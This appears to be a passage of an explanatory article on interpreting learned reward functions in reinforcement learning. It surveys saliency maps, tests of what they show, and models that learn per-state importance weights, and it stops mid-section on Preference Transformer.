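# Explaining Learned Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning: State Attribution and the Problem of Testing It

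## What is a learned reward function, and what does explaining it mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that takes a situation, or a step from one situation to the next, and returns a number. For a video game, a programmer can write this rule in one line that gives one unit of reward for every point scored. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for driving a car or giving good advice, so engineers instead fit a function to people's preferences or behavior. This is called a *learned reward function*, or *reward model*. It is usually a neural network, whose numerical parameters nobody can read. Explaining such a function means finding out what it rewards, preferably before an agent has acted on it.

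Suppose an agent moves about a grid, one square at a time, and must reach a goal square six moves away. The *state* is the current situation, here the positions of the agent and the goal. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One run produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. The *reward* is 1 for the move that lands on the goal and 0 for every other move, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Most algorithms discount future rewards, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ somewhat below 1. If γ is 0.9, an agent that goes straight to the goal collects its reward on the sixth move, five steps after the first, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent that arrives on the tenth move gets 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Without discounting, both returns would be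 1, so the agent would gain nothing by taking the shorter route.

### Three ways to learn a reward

Rewards written by hand can go wrong even in tasks that look simple. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) points out that a designer who wants a simulated body to walk steadily has to weigh speed, energy use and an upright torso against one another and combine them into one number. The written objective may also leave out something its users care about, or contain a quirk that the agent learns to exploit. These problems have led researchers to learn rewards from data, which the experiments on explanation do in three ways.

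The simplest method is regression. The experimenter already has a reward function, computes its value on many transitions (a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows), and trains a network to predict those values. This has no engineering use, since the reward function is already available, but it lets the experimenter compare the copy with the original. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained their networks this way on 11-by-11 greyscale pictures of a grid and on frames of Atari games, with transitions from an expert policy. Exact labels should give a better copy than noisy and biased human data could, so if even this copy computes the wrong thing, there is little reason to trust a reward function learned from people without examining it.

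In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates a task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. If the demonstrations in the grid all run straight to the top right corner, a reward on that corner would explain them. So would a function that gives a positive reward for each step towards the corner and a negative reward for each step away. Even a reward of 0 everywhere fits, because it makes every route optimal, so the algorithm needs a further assumption to choose between reward functions. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. The reward function is part of the discriminator, and the agent trains on that reward until its moves are hard to tell from the expert's.

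Preference learning asks less of people, who need only compare. A judge sees two segments, short stretches of trajectory, and says which is better. To turn such verdicts into a reward function, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the returns of two segments to the probability of preferring one of them. Write R_A for the sum of the learned rewards along segment A, and R_B for the sum along segment B. Then

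P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the returns are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and equal returns give 0.5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, this penalty is about 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. If the judge called them equally good, the penalty is the average of the two. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on the reward function.

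The judge can also be a program. In a synthetic experiment, the program computes each segment's return under a known function, the *true reward*, and draws its verdicts from the same formula. The experimenter then knows what the network should have learned.

The formula implicitly assumes that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally towards the sum. Kim and colleagues doubt that either assumption describes human judges, who watch a segment as a film clip, so that early events affect how they see later ones, and who react strongly to remarkable moments. The data provide little information about individual steps, because each judgment compares two whole segments. The network therefore has to learn how to divide the credit for a segment among its steps.

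### Why inspect the reward and not only the policy

People usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the rollouts, which are the trajectories the policy produces. Suppose the grid agent ends up circling in a corner. The learned function may reward the corner, or it may correctly reward the goal, but the training algorithm failed to find the way there. The rollout looks the same in both cases, which is a main reason Michaud and colleagues want to examine the reward directly. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, add that training a policy in a complex environment takes a lot of computation, so comparing several candidate rewards this way is slow. People also often learn a reward to reuse it where the environment behaves differently, and nobody can train and test a policy under every variation.

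Good rollouts can also mislead, because a learned reward function may depend on a spurious feature, one that accompanies the reward without causing it. Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from research on imitation, in which a car's dashboard shows a light whenever the driver brakes. A function learned from watching the driver might reward braking when the light is on. Nothing looks wrong in the data, because the light and the braking always coincide, but the light is not why the driver brakes. The function fails when the two stop coinciding.

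If the true reward is known, a shortcut is to compute its distance from the learned function. Gleave and others proposed a measure of this distance, called EPIC, in 2020. But people learn rewards when they cannot write down the true one, so they cannot use EPIC to check whether the learned function is right.

A more ambitious argument is that goals are simpler than the behaviour that reaches them. Michaud and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to stay about as complex as they are now, or to become more complex only slowly, while the policies of more capable agents become steadily harder to understand. If so, the advantage of interpreting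 the reward function instead of the policy would grow over time.

This argument is about the goals people have, but a learned reward function is a network's estimate of such a goal, and the estimate may be complex even if the goal is simple. Jenner and Gleave ran into this problem. They simplified reward functions by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s', where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state. The policy can't influence the starting state, so shaping changes the rewards but not which policies are best. Jenner and Gleave searched all the shaped versions of a given reward for one that is close to 0 on most transitions, or one that varies smoothly over time.

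The search recovered something close to the original when it was given a hand-written reward for a single goal square that had been deliberately obscured by shaping. It did much worse on rewards learned in the same grid. The function learned from preferences still looked very noisy, and the one from AIRL was even further from the true reward. Two standard methods therefore produced functions that no one could read at a glance, even though the goal was very simple. The experiment is small and tries only one family of simplifications, but it is evidence against assuming that a learned reward will be easy to understand whenever its goal is simple.

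A fault in the learned reward does not always produce a fault in the agent, so an accurate report of the fault can mislead about how the agent will perform. In one grid that Michaud and colleagues studied, the goal appears in one of two corners, and the learned function in effect penalised the sight of a goal block instead of rewarding arrival. The two are nearly equivalent in that grid, because an agent standing on the goal covers it. Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners. The learned function now returned about 0 on arrival and slightly negative values elsewhere, where the true reward gives 1 and 0. Policies trained on the two functions nevertheless earned almost identical returns.

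The harm would come in some other environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent trained on this reward would head for the object and never reach a goal. Behaviour depends on how rewards compare with one another, so little can be learned from their size alone. Multiplying every reward by a large positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can alter it substantially, even if the numbers barely change. Inspecting the reward also cannot reveal failures that arise in training the policy, so studying policies is still useful.

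### What an explanation can tell

"Explaining a reward" covers several tasks. One is to find which part of an input produced the reward. If a learned function gives 0.9 to the last move of the grid agent, that number might come from the pixels of the goal, those of the agent, or something irrelevant at the edge of the picture. The answer is an *input attribution*, a score for each part of one input that measures how much that part affects the output. When the input is an image, a saliency map displays the scores as a picture.

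A *state attribution* scores each state or time step of a trajectory by how much it contributes to the predicted return or preference. Under the true reward in the grid example, the sixth move gets all the credit and the first five get none. State attributions are easy to confuse with input attributions because both highlight something, but an input attribution for the sixth move doesn't show whether that move counted for more than the second.

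If the return is a plain sum of rewards, each step contributes its own reward, and printing those rewards is enough to attribute the return to states. It is not enough when the reward at one step depends on earlier steps, or when the model gives the steps unequal weight. Both are true of the model of Kim and colleagues, which learns a *state weight* for each time step and multiplies the reward at that step by it.

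A counterfactual explanation shows what would have scored differently by changing the input and observing the output. For example, one could keep the move the same, delete the goal from the picture, and check whether the output is still 0.9. To understand the function across all states, one can approximate it with a simpler rule, such as a small decision tree. Such a rule is easy to read, but wherever it disagrees with the network, it misdescribes the reward the agent trains on. Michaud and colleagues preferred to study the network itself because a simpler approximation may lack the flaw one is looking for.

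Methods differ not only in which of these questions they answer but also in when the explanation arises. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls a method intrinsic if the model is readable by design, and post-hoc if the explanation is produced after training. Saliency maps are post-hoc. Bewley and Lécué (2022) present an intrinsic method that learns a reward function from preferences as a tree. Each branching point tests a property of the state and action, and each leaf holds a reward, so the tree is both the reward function and its explanation. State weights fall somewhere between, because they are part of the model's computation but the network that computes them is as opaque as any other.

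Most research in this area has explained agents rather than rewards. The survey by Saulières covers more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of events. Only 14 works rely on the reward function alone for interpretability, and several of those write the reward as an automaton or a logical formula and were never meant as explanations. The count is somewhat too low because the bibliography omits Michaud and colleagues, but Jenner and Gleave also found only "a handful" of studies of learned rewards in 2022. Another ten works in the survey explain an agent's action by the reward it expects, most of them by splitting the reward into named components. These works treat the reward itself as already understood.

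The works most similar to state attribution are among the 13 on sequences, four of which identify the most important elements of a run. One of them, a 2021 method called EDGE, learns to predict the final reward of an episode and marks the time steps on which the prediction depends, such as the moments that decided a lost game of Pong. In Pong, a known rule determines the outcome. State attribution must instead find the moments that matter to a learned reward function, a network whose score for the run may be wrong.

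## What do saliency maps show about a learned reward?

Finding which part of one input a reward depends on is easier than finding which moments of a run matter, because it requires only the reward function and a single transition. The tools for doing this come from image classification. Michaud and colleagues applied two of them to learned rewards in 2020, and believed they were the first to use neural network interpretability methods on reward functions.

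### How to compute a map

A *gradient map* shows, for each pixel, how much the reward would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Michaud and colleagues' network takes two pictures of the grid, one before the move and one after, each 11 by 11 pixels, for a total of 242 numbers. The network computes the reward for this transition, and backpropagation, the same calculation used to train it, then gives the derivative of the reward with respect to every input number in one pass. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.02, that pixel's derivative is 2. Plotting the size of each derivative at its pixel's position gives two maps, one for each picture.

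A *blur map*, or occlusion map, changes the input more than a gradient map does and needs no derivatives. Greydanus and others devised it in 2018 for agents that play Atari games. Researchers blur a small patch of the image, feed the altered image to the network, and record how much the reward changes. Repeating this across the image gives a heat map. Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is or, if the input contains several frames, how it is moving. Michaud and colleagues recommend blur maps for large images, where the relevant object is a block of pixels and no single pixel matters much. They prefer gradient maps when each input number means something by itself, as in their small grid.

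A gradient describes the slope at one point, so it can be 0 for something the reward depends on heavily. Suppose a reward rises in step with a quantity x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the whole reward would vanish if x fell to 0. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input b, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

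attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂R(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt.

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the entire reward. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to the reward for x minus the reward for the baseline. However, the attributions depend on the choice of baseline.

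Blurring has its own limitations, which follow from the procedure itself. If two regions carry the same information, blurring either one leaves the other intact, so both can look unimportant. Blurring an empty region changes almost nothing, so the map cannot show that a reward depends on something being absent. Both kinds of map usually display only the size of an effect, so a bright patch may be raising or lowering the reward.

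### From a map to a rule in the grid

Michaud and colleagues placed the goal at random in the top left or bottom right corner at the start of each episode. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent's move covers a goal block that was visible before the move. Computing this reward requires the pictures from both before and after the move, because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. But in gradient maps for six transitions, the gradients were far larger in the picture after the move than in the one before, so the network could not be following the environment's rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere after the move, and 1 otherwise.

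The map alone could not have established this, because a rule that rewards the agent for standing in a corner would also use only the second picture. That rule would probably fit most of the training data too, since an expert has no reason to visit the wrong corner. To test their guess, Michaud and colleagues made transitions by hand. When they removed the goal from the grid, the network returned a value close to 1, although the true reward was 0. When they put two goals in the grid, arriving at one of them scored about 0. This counts against the corner rule, which would have given 1.

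In the third test, Michaud and colleagues filled the grid with many goals. The true reward was 1 and their guess predicted 0, but the learned reward was a large negative number. Their guess used the right feature in the wrong formula. The corrected reading, a penalty on visible goals, still doesn't determine the exact formula. "One minus the number of visible goals" fits all three tests, but it would give −1 when the agent is walking in a grid with two goals, where they saw only slightly negative values.

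### The score display in Seaquest

For the Atari games, Michaud and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict a reward of 1 whenever the player scores and 0 otherwise. The input was a stack of the four latest frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the blur map was usually brightest at the ball. This makes sense because a ball close to the bricks and moving towards them will probably score, while one far away cannot. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the brightest region was the score display.

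The difference is due to when each game updates its score display. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so the network can predict the reward from whether the score pixels changed between frames, without reading the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, so the display doesn't help predict the reward. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing the score from the screen without changing the networks. The output for Breakout stayed the same, while the output for Seaquest became very noisy.

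They then trained agents for 10 million time steps on either the true reward or the learned one, with the on-screen score either visible or deleted. The returns below measure the true reward.

| Game | Score display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | deleted | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
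| Seaquest | deleted | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Deleting the score reduced the return of agents trained on the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, even though the Breakout reward had not changed. The maps had suggested that the deletion would ruin the Seaquest agent and leave the Breakout agent unaffected. Agents trained on the true reward also lost 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout, so part of the loss must have another source. Deleting the score changes the agent's input as well as the reward model's, and the table gives no spread across runs, so the table is poor evidence of how much the shortcut hurt performance. It does show that a reward function could lose its main feature and still train a Seaquest agent that Michaud and colleagues judged better than random.

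As in the grid with two goals, a large change in the reward's output did not ruin the policy. Michaud and colleagues argue that the maps could not predict this because the methods treat every change in output as equally important. They call saliency maps conservative, meaning that the maps flag many harmless differences along with the serious ones. They also warn that the maps may fail to reveal a problem and so give engineers a false sense of security.

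Michaud and colleagues also found that integrated gradients performed poorly in their setting. So did three other methods: Guided Grad-CAM, which combines pixel gradients with a coarse map from a convolutional layer; DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input; and Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a part over all orders of adding the parts. Michaud and colleagues give no figures for this, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would do elsewhere. The choice of baseline may partly explain the poor results, though they do not suggest this. The reward function in the grid gives a picture without a goal a score close to 1, so an empty picture would be far from neutral as a starting point.

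### Small slopes with large effects

Michaud and colleagues trained on exact labels, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used synthetic preferences. Their paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, includes gradient maps of the learned rewards in simulated robot tasks where the inputs are named quantities such as distances and speeds. In one task, Reacher, a jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target, and the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward agreed with 96.6% of the preferences in a test set. But an arm trained on this reward folded up and spun, and it succeeded in only 10% of runs, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning arm a return of 45.0 and the successful arm only 3.4, so the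 failure came from the reward and not from the algorithm that trained the arm.

Tien and colleagues kept the signs of the gradients, so their map showed that the learned reward increased with the vertical offset between tip and target, where it should have decreased. The reward also increased slightly with the speed of each joint, because the training data happened to contain somewhat more states that combined high speed with high reward. Such a small slope is easy to dismiss in a gradient map, so they added a second map showing the range each quantity covered during a run. For the joint speeds, this range was very large. With invented numbers, a slope of 0.05 over a range of 40 adds 2 to the reward, while a slope of 0.5 over a range of 0.2 adds only 0.1. The arm did far better when they removed the inputs that play no part in the true reward, including the speeds, which supports the diagnosis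 that joint speed was distorting the learned reward.

However, the ranges came from a run of the spinning arm, so someone had to train an agent on the faulty reward before making the second map. An auditor who wants to find the fault before an agent is trained has only the ranges in the training data, where the arm did not spin that fast.

Another of their tasks shows a fault that gradients can miss. A robot has to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth, and it approaches from the front in almost every training run. The learned reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so the robot tried to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Tien and colleagues do not mention that the difference and the distance have the same slope in front of the face. A gradient map of an ordinary feeding motion would therefore look the same for the correct reward and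 the faulty one.

### Testing what people read into the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined whether the conclusions researchers drew from saliency maps of agents were true. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained something about its behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental evidence, and for one of these the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

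Atrey and colleagues proposed writing each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this concept, and the concept produces this behaviour. They then changed the game using ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object, and drew the maps again. If the agent had learned the concept, the bright region should follow the object. Moving an object within the game also avoids a problem with blurring, which produces pictures that the game never could. Atrey and colleagues point out that the network's output for such pictures may not mean much. They tested gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking one whole object at a time.

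The first claim, a famous one, was that agents playing Breakout aim for the tunnel they knock through the bricks to send the ball behind the wall. People inferred this because the saliency maps are bright at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen, which a general concept of a tunnel would not explain.

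In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright in the saliency map as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways: they reset it to 0 every few steps, showed random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3000. The agents' rewards changed, usually because the agents died earlier, but the brightness of the score in the map followed almost the same course as in the normal game. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The score did matter to the agents, as its brightness suggested, but the map gave almost no indication of how much damage a given change would do.

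The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they come closer. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression themselves from watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience was weak, and its sign varied among the five enemies. When they moved the enemies directly, every correlation was between -0.07 and 0.07. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot support explanations without other evidence.

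Much of this applies to reward functions, since the maps are calculated in the same way and people still interpret highlighted pixels as objects. In Seaquest, the map marked which pixels mattered. The idea that the reward depends on the score changing came from knowing when the game updates its display, and testing it required a deletion. The link to behaviour is weaker for rewards than for agents, because a reward function has no behaviour until someone trains an agent on it. But a reward function is easier to experiment on, because it returns a number for any transition without anyone having to play out an episode. The hand-made grids are experiments of the kind that Atrey and colleagues ask for, although a grid full of goals is as unlike the training data as a blurred frame. The problem also occurs outside games. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found that linear attributions for two reward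 models of language models did not predict which components had a causal effect.

### Reward maps and value maps

Many saliency maps of agents show a value estimate, which is easily confused with a reward. A reward scores one step, while a Q-value, the most common value estimate, predicts the whole return from taking a given action now. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares maps of the two in Gopher, a game in which a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher (a reward of 0.8) or filling in its holes (0.15). The agent learned a separate Q-value and reward prediction for each source of reward. The maps use Grad-CAM, which weights the features of a convolutional layer by their gradients and gives a coarse picture.

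In a state where the farmer had just filled a hole, the saliency map of the Q-value for hole-filling highlighted the scoreboard. The map of the predicted reward highlighted the ground at the left and the farmer's body, which are relevant but imprecise. Lu and colleagues explain that a Q-value compresses a long stretch of the future into one number, which can blur the relation between cause and effect. The score rises because the farmer earned a reward, so a map that highlights the score shows an effect of the reward instead of its cause.

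Reward maps may not always be the better guide. The comparison is an illustration from a single state, and in Seaquest it was the reward map that highlighted the score. The score display helps the prediction there only if it changes in time. The Gopher network also had separate labels for each kind of reward. When Lu and colleagues supplied only the total reward and left the network to divide it, the maps highlighted a passing bird or had no clear focus.

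Lu and colleagues also trained masks that let through only some parts of the state, guided by either rewards or Q-values. The reward-guided masks looked cleaner in Gopher, but the Q-guided masks came closer to the correct answer in a toy task where the relevant parts of the state were known in advance. The two kinds of map are therefore not interchangeable, and if a map of an agent's value estimate highlights the scoreboard, that is no evidence that the reward model relies on it.

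### Saliency in 2025 and 2026

Saliency maps of learned rewards still seem to be rare, and recent work on agents doesn't always use saliency to make pictures for people to inspect. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an image encoder by computing the gradients of a value function, keeping the pixels with the largest gradients and masking the rest. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the field has used saliency mainly for exploration and tries to turn it into a systematic measurement. *SIR* (2026) judges its Grad-CAM maps ineffective for interpreting the model. As a robot closed a drawer, the highlighted area moved between the arm, the gripper and the drawer, and over the whole run it covered nearly the entire image.

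For learned rewards, *Masked IRL* (2025) turns the perturbation test into part of the training. The method adds random noise to one element of the state at a time and measures how much the reward changes. If a mask marks that element as irrelevant to the instruction, the change counts as a penalty:

penalty = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |R(s with noise in element j) − R(s)|,

where mⱼ is 1 for a relevant element and 0 for an irrelevant one. The reward function thus learns to ignore what the mask rules out. A side effect, by simple reasoning, is that a perturbation map loses much of its worth as an independent check on such a model. Low sensitivity to the masked elements is what the training asked for, and it would appear on the map even if the mask were wrong.

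Camera-based reward models for robots can be tested with a cruder kind of occlusion that removes a whole view. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a robot that opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, while the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Most of the models gave credit from the front view but not from the wrist view. In this run, at least, their scores depended on whether the outcome was visible.

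In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. The task was to open the middle one of several drawers. After a policy was trained on Robometer, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. A heat map would be little help here. The pixels of the wrong drawer ought to affect the score, since opening it is a mistake, and a map that shows only the size of an effect would be equally bright whether the model penalised or rewarded that mistake.

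Luo and colleagues instead re-rendered each run with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position, and had Robometer score the new frames. Moving the wrong drawer in a run could then no longer raise its score. For policies trained on these scores, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On a physical robot, policies trained on the original scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for policies trained on the new scores. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, and someone must first suspect that the unnamed objects affect the scores.

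## How can a reward model learn which states matter?

A saliency map explains the reward for one input, and someone has to choose that input. In a small grid, a handful of transitions may be enough, but a run of an Atari game has thousands of frames, and in most of them nothing happens that affects the score. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, describe this as a problem of sample selection. In a maze, a stretch of path picked at random probably leads to a dead end, so explaining the rewards along it reveals little about how the agent is meant to reach the goal. People who pick frames by hand will choose ones that look important to them, and may overlook one that matters only in the network's calculations.

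Zhang and Kashima therefore train a model that fits a reward function to preferences and learns a weight for every state at the same time. The states with the highest weights can then serve as examples. The method assumes that only a few states in a long segment decide which segment the judge prefers. Their main example is BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player's ship shoots at enemy spacecraft. The frames that matter to the game are mostly those with an enemy in view.

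In research on agents, Amir and Amir (2018) measure a state's importance by subtracting the Q-value of the worst action from that of the best, as *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) recounts. A state scores high if a wrong move there would greatly reduce the expected return. But this measure requires an agent's value estimates, and it picks out the moments when a decision matters, which may come long before the moment that earns the reward.

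### A weight for every state

The model has three parts. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each state s into a vector e(s) of d numbers. A second network, the weighting network, reads this vector and returns a single number w(s), the weight. The third part is a reward vector θ, also of d numbers, which is the same for all states. To represent a whole segment, the model adds up the encoded states, each multiplied by its weight:

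v = Σ w(s) e(s).

The predicted return is the inner product of θ and v, so each state contributes

R(s) = w(s) × (θ · e(s)).

For example, a segment might have two states, and the encoder might have two outputs. The first state has the vector (2, 1) and weight 0.9, and the second has (0, 3) and weight 0. The weighted sum v is then (1.8, 0.9). If θ is (1, 0.5), the return is 1.8 + 0.45 = 2.25, all from the first state. With a weight of 1, the second state would have added 1.5.

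The returns of two segments then enter the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. Weights can be negative, so Zhang and Kashima rank states by the absolute value of their weights. A weight depends only on the state, so a frame has the same weight in every segment that contains it. An agent trained on this model receives R(s) as its reward, which includes the weight as a multiplier.

Nothing in this design makes the weights sparse. For that, Zhang and Kashima add two penalties to the preference loss:

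L = L_preference + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

L₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it penalises the model for every state it relies on. L₂ adds up the squared differences between the weights of neighbouring states. This second penalty is there because events take time. An enemy, for example, takes several frames to approach the ship. A single weight of 1 among zeros gives an L₁ of 1 and an L₂ of 2. Spreading that weight equally over three neighbouring frames leaves L₁ at 1 but reduces L₂ to about 0.22, so the model tends to mark short runs of frames.

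When Zhang and Kashima applied both penalties from the start, almost all the weights ended up near 0. They suggest that a new network's small random parameters make the weights start close to 0, and the penalties hold them there before the preferences have had much effect. To avoid this, they increased λ₁ and λ₂ gradually during training. The model first learns to predict the preferences with little penalty, and the growing penalties then push it to cut contributions it doesn't need. They chose the final values from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 by checking the model on a tenth of the preferences, and this choice partly determines how many states look important.

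*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) uses similar penalties without preferences. One network learns to predict the return of a trajectory, and a second learns a mask over the states. The masked trajectory must still lead to the right prediction. A mask that marked every state as critical would meet this requirement, so a second penalty keeps the mask small. A third penalty uses the inverted mask to make the remaining states useless for predicting the return. The model of Zhang and Kashima does not need this third penalty because its return is a weighted sum, so a state with weight 0 adds nothing to it.

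### What the weights picked out in BeamRider

Zhang and Kashima used 17 datasets of recorded runs, nine from Atari games and eight from simulated walking robots. For each dataset, they sampled 250 trajectories, cut three 60-step segments from each trajectory, and formed 5,000 pairs of segments. A program, rather than people, labelled every pair three times using the true reward and the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhang and Kashima also hid the score display from the reward model, which rules out the shortcut that Michaud and colleagues had found in Seaquest. After training, at least half the weights in every dataset lay between −0.1 and 0.1.

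For BeamRider they examined 60 segments, half from the training data and half new. In each segment they took the state with the largest absolute weight, viewed it with the frames before and after it, and sorted the results into ten categories.

| What the frames show | Share | Critical, in the researchers' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The player's ship is destroyed | 25% | yes |
| The player has fired, with enemies present | 16.7% | yes |
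| Enemies approach | 11.6% | yes |
| An enemy is destroyed | 11.6% | yes |
| Enemies and enemy missiles approach | 3.3% | yes |
| The player has fired, with enemies and enemy missiles present | 3.3% | yes |
| An enemy is destroyed, with enemies and enemy missiles present | 3.3% | yes |
| The ship flies in open space | 11.7% | no |
| The screen flickers | 8.3% | no |
| The player has fired in open space | 5% | no |

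The seven categories that Zhang and Kashima considered critical contain 45 segments (74.8%, after rounding), and the other three contain 15 (25%).

They found two faults in the learned reward this way. First, when the player loses a ship, the largest weight falls on frames in which the count of remaining lives has already dropped, although the missile hit earlier. Second, because the screen flickers when a ship or an enemy explodes, the model had learned to treat flickering as important even when nothing else was visible. This is a spurious feature of the same kind as the score in Seaquest. Someone choosing frames by hand would probably not have picked one that shows only a flicker, so the automatic selection helped to find this fault.

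The first fault may have another cause, which Zhang and Kashima do not consider. Their smoothness penalty discourages abrupt jumps in weight, but the weight should jump at the start of an event. The late weights could therefore come from the penalty rather than from an error in what the model learned about the game.

The largest category is also puzzling because BeamRider gives points for destroying enemies and takes none away when the player loses a ship, so the true reward at that moment should be 0. Perhaps the model learned that segments with a lost ship tend to have low returns, because the player stops scoring for a while, or it may confuse one explosion with another. Zhang and Kashima counted these frames as successes because losing a ship matters to the player, but that doesn't show that the learned reward for them is correct.

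The 74.8% figure also has no baseline. Zhang and Kashima sorted the frames themselves and did not sort random frames for comparison, so a reader cannot tell how often frames with small weights also contain an enemy or an explosion. For the walking robots, however, they devised a quantitative removal test, which deletes highly weighted states from expert runs.

### Does the weighting cost performance?

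A more readable reward model is less attractive if it trains worse agents. Zhang and Kashima compared theirs with the standard model, which sums rewards with equal weight, and with T-REX, a method that learns from rankings of whole trajectories. They report that their model beat the standard one on nine of the 17 datasets, but the returns they list show that it also did better on a tenth, the expert data for Halfcheetah, a running robot (11,300 against 11,252).

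Few of these wins are clear. In the racing game Enduro the average return rose from 628 to 915, and in Boxing from −9.1 to 21.1. In Hero it rose from 1,044 to 4,398, but with a standard error of 2,046 over five repetitions. In Pong the scores were −19.86 and −19.89. The worst possible score is −21, so both agents lost nearly every point.

Zhang and Kashima name four datasets on which their model did worse by more than a small margin. The return fell from 156 to 108 in Seaquest. On data from moderately skilled agents, it fell from 1,730 to 1,589 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 3,287 to 3,111 for the four-legged Ant. The fourth loss, on expert data for the two-legged Walker2d, was only about 7 points out of nearly 5,000. They suspect that the model does worse when the true reward is dense, meaning almost every step earns something. A walking robot earns reward for its speed at every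 step, so a penalty that drives most weights to 0 pushes the model to ignore most of what it should learn.

The walking tasks are also a weak test of a reward function. They come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids D4RL because earlier work had shown that agents can earn high returns on it even with incorrect rewards. Results on these eight datasets make it plausible that the weights do little harm, but they are not good evidence that the reward is correct.

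### Weights that depend on the whole segment

Kim and colleagues introduced weights to predict human judgments better, and treated the explanation as a secondary benefit. Their model, Preference Transformer, is built on attention, a mechanism by which a network computes how much each element of a sequence should affect its processing of another.

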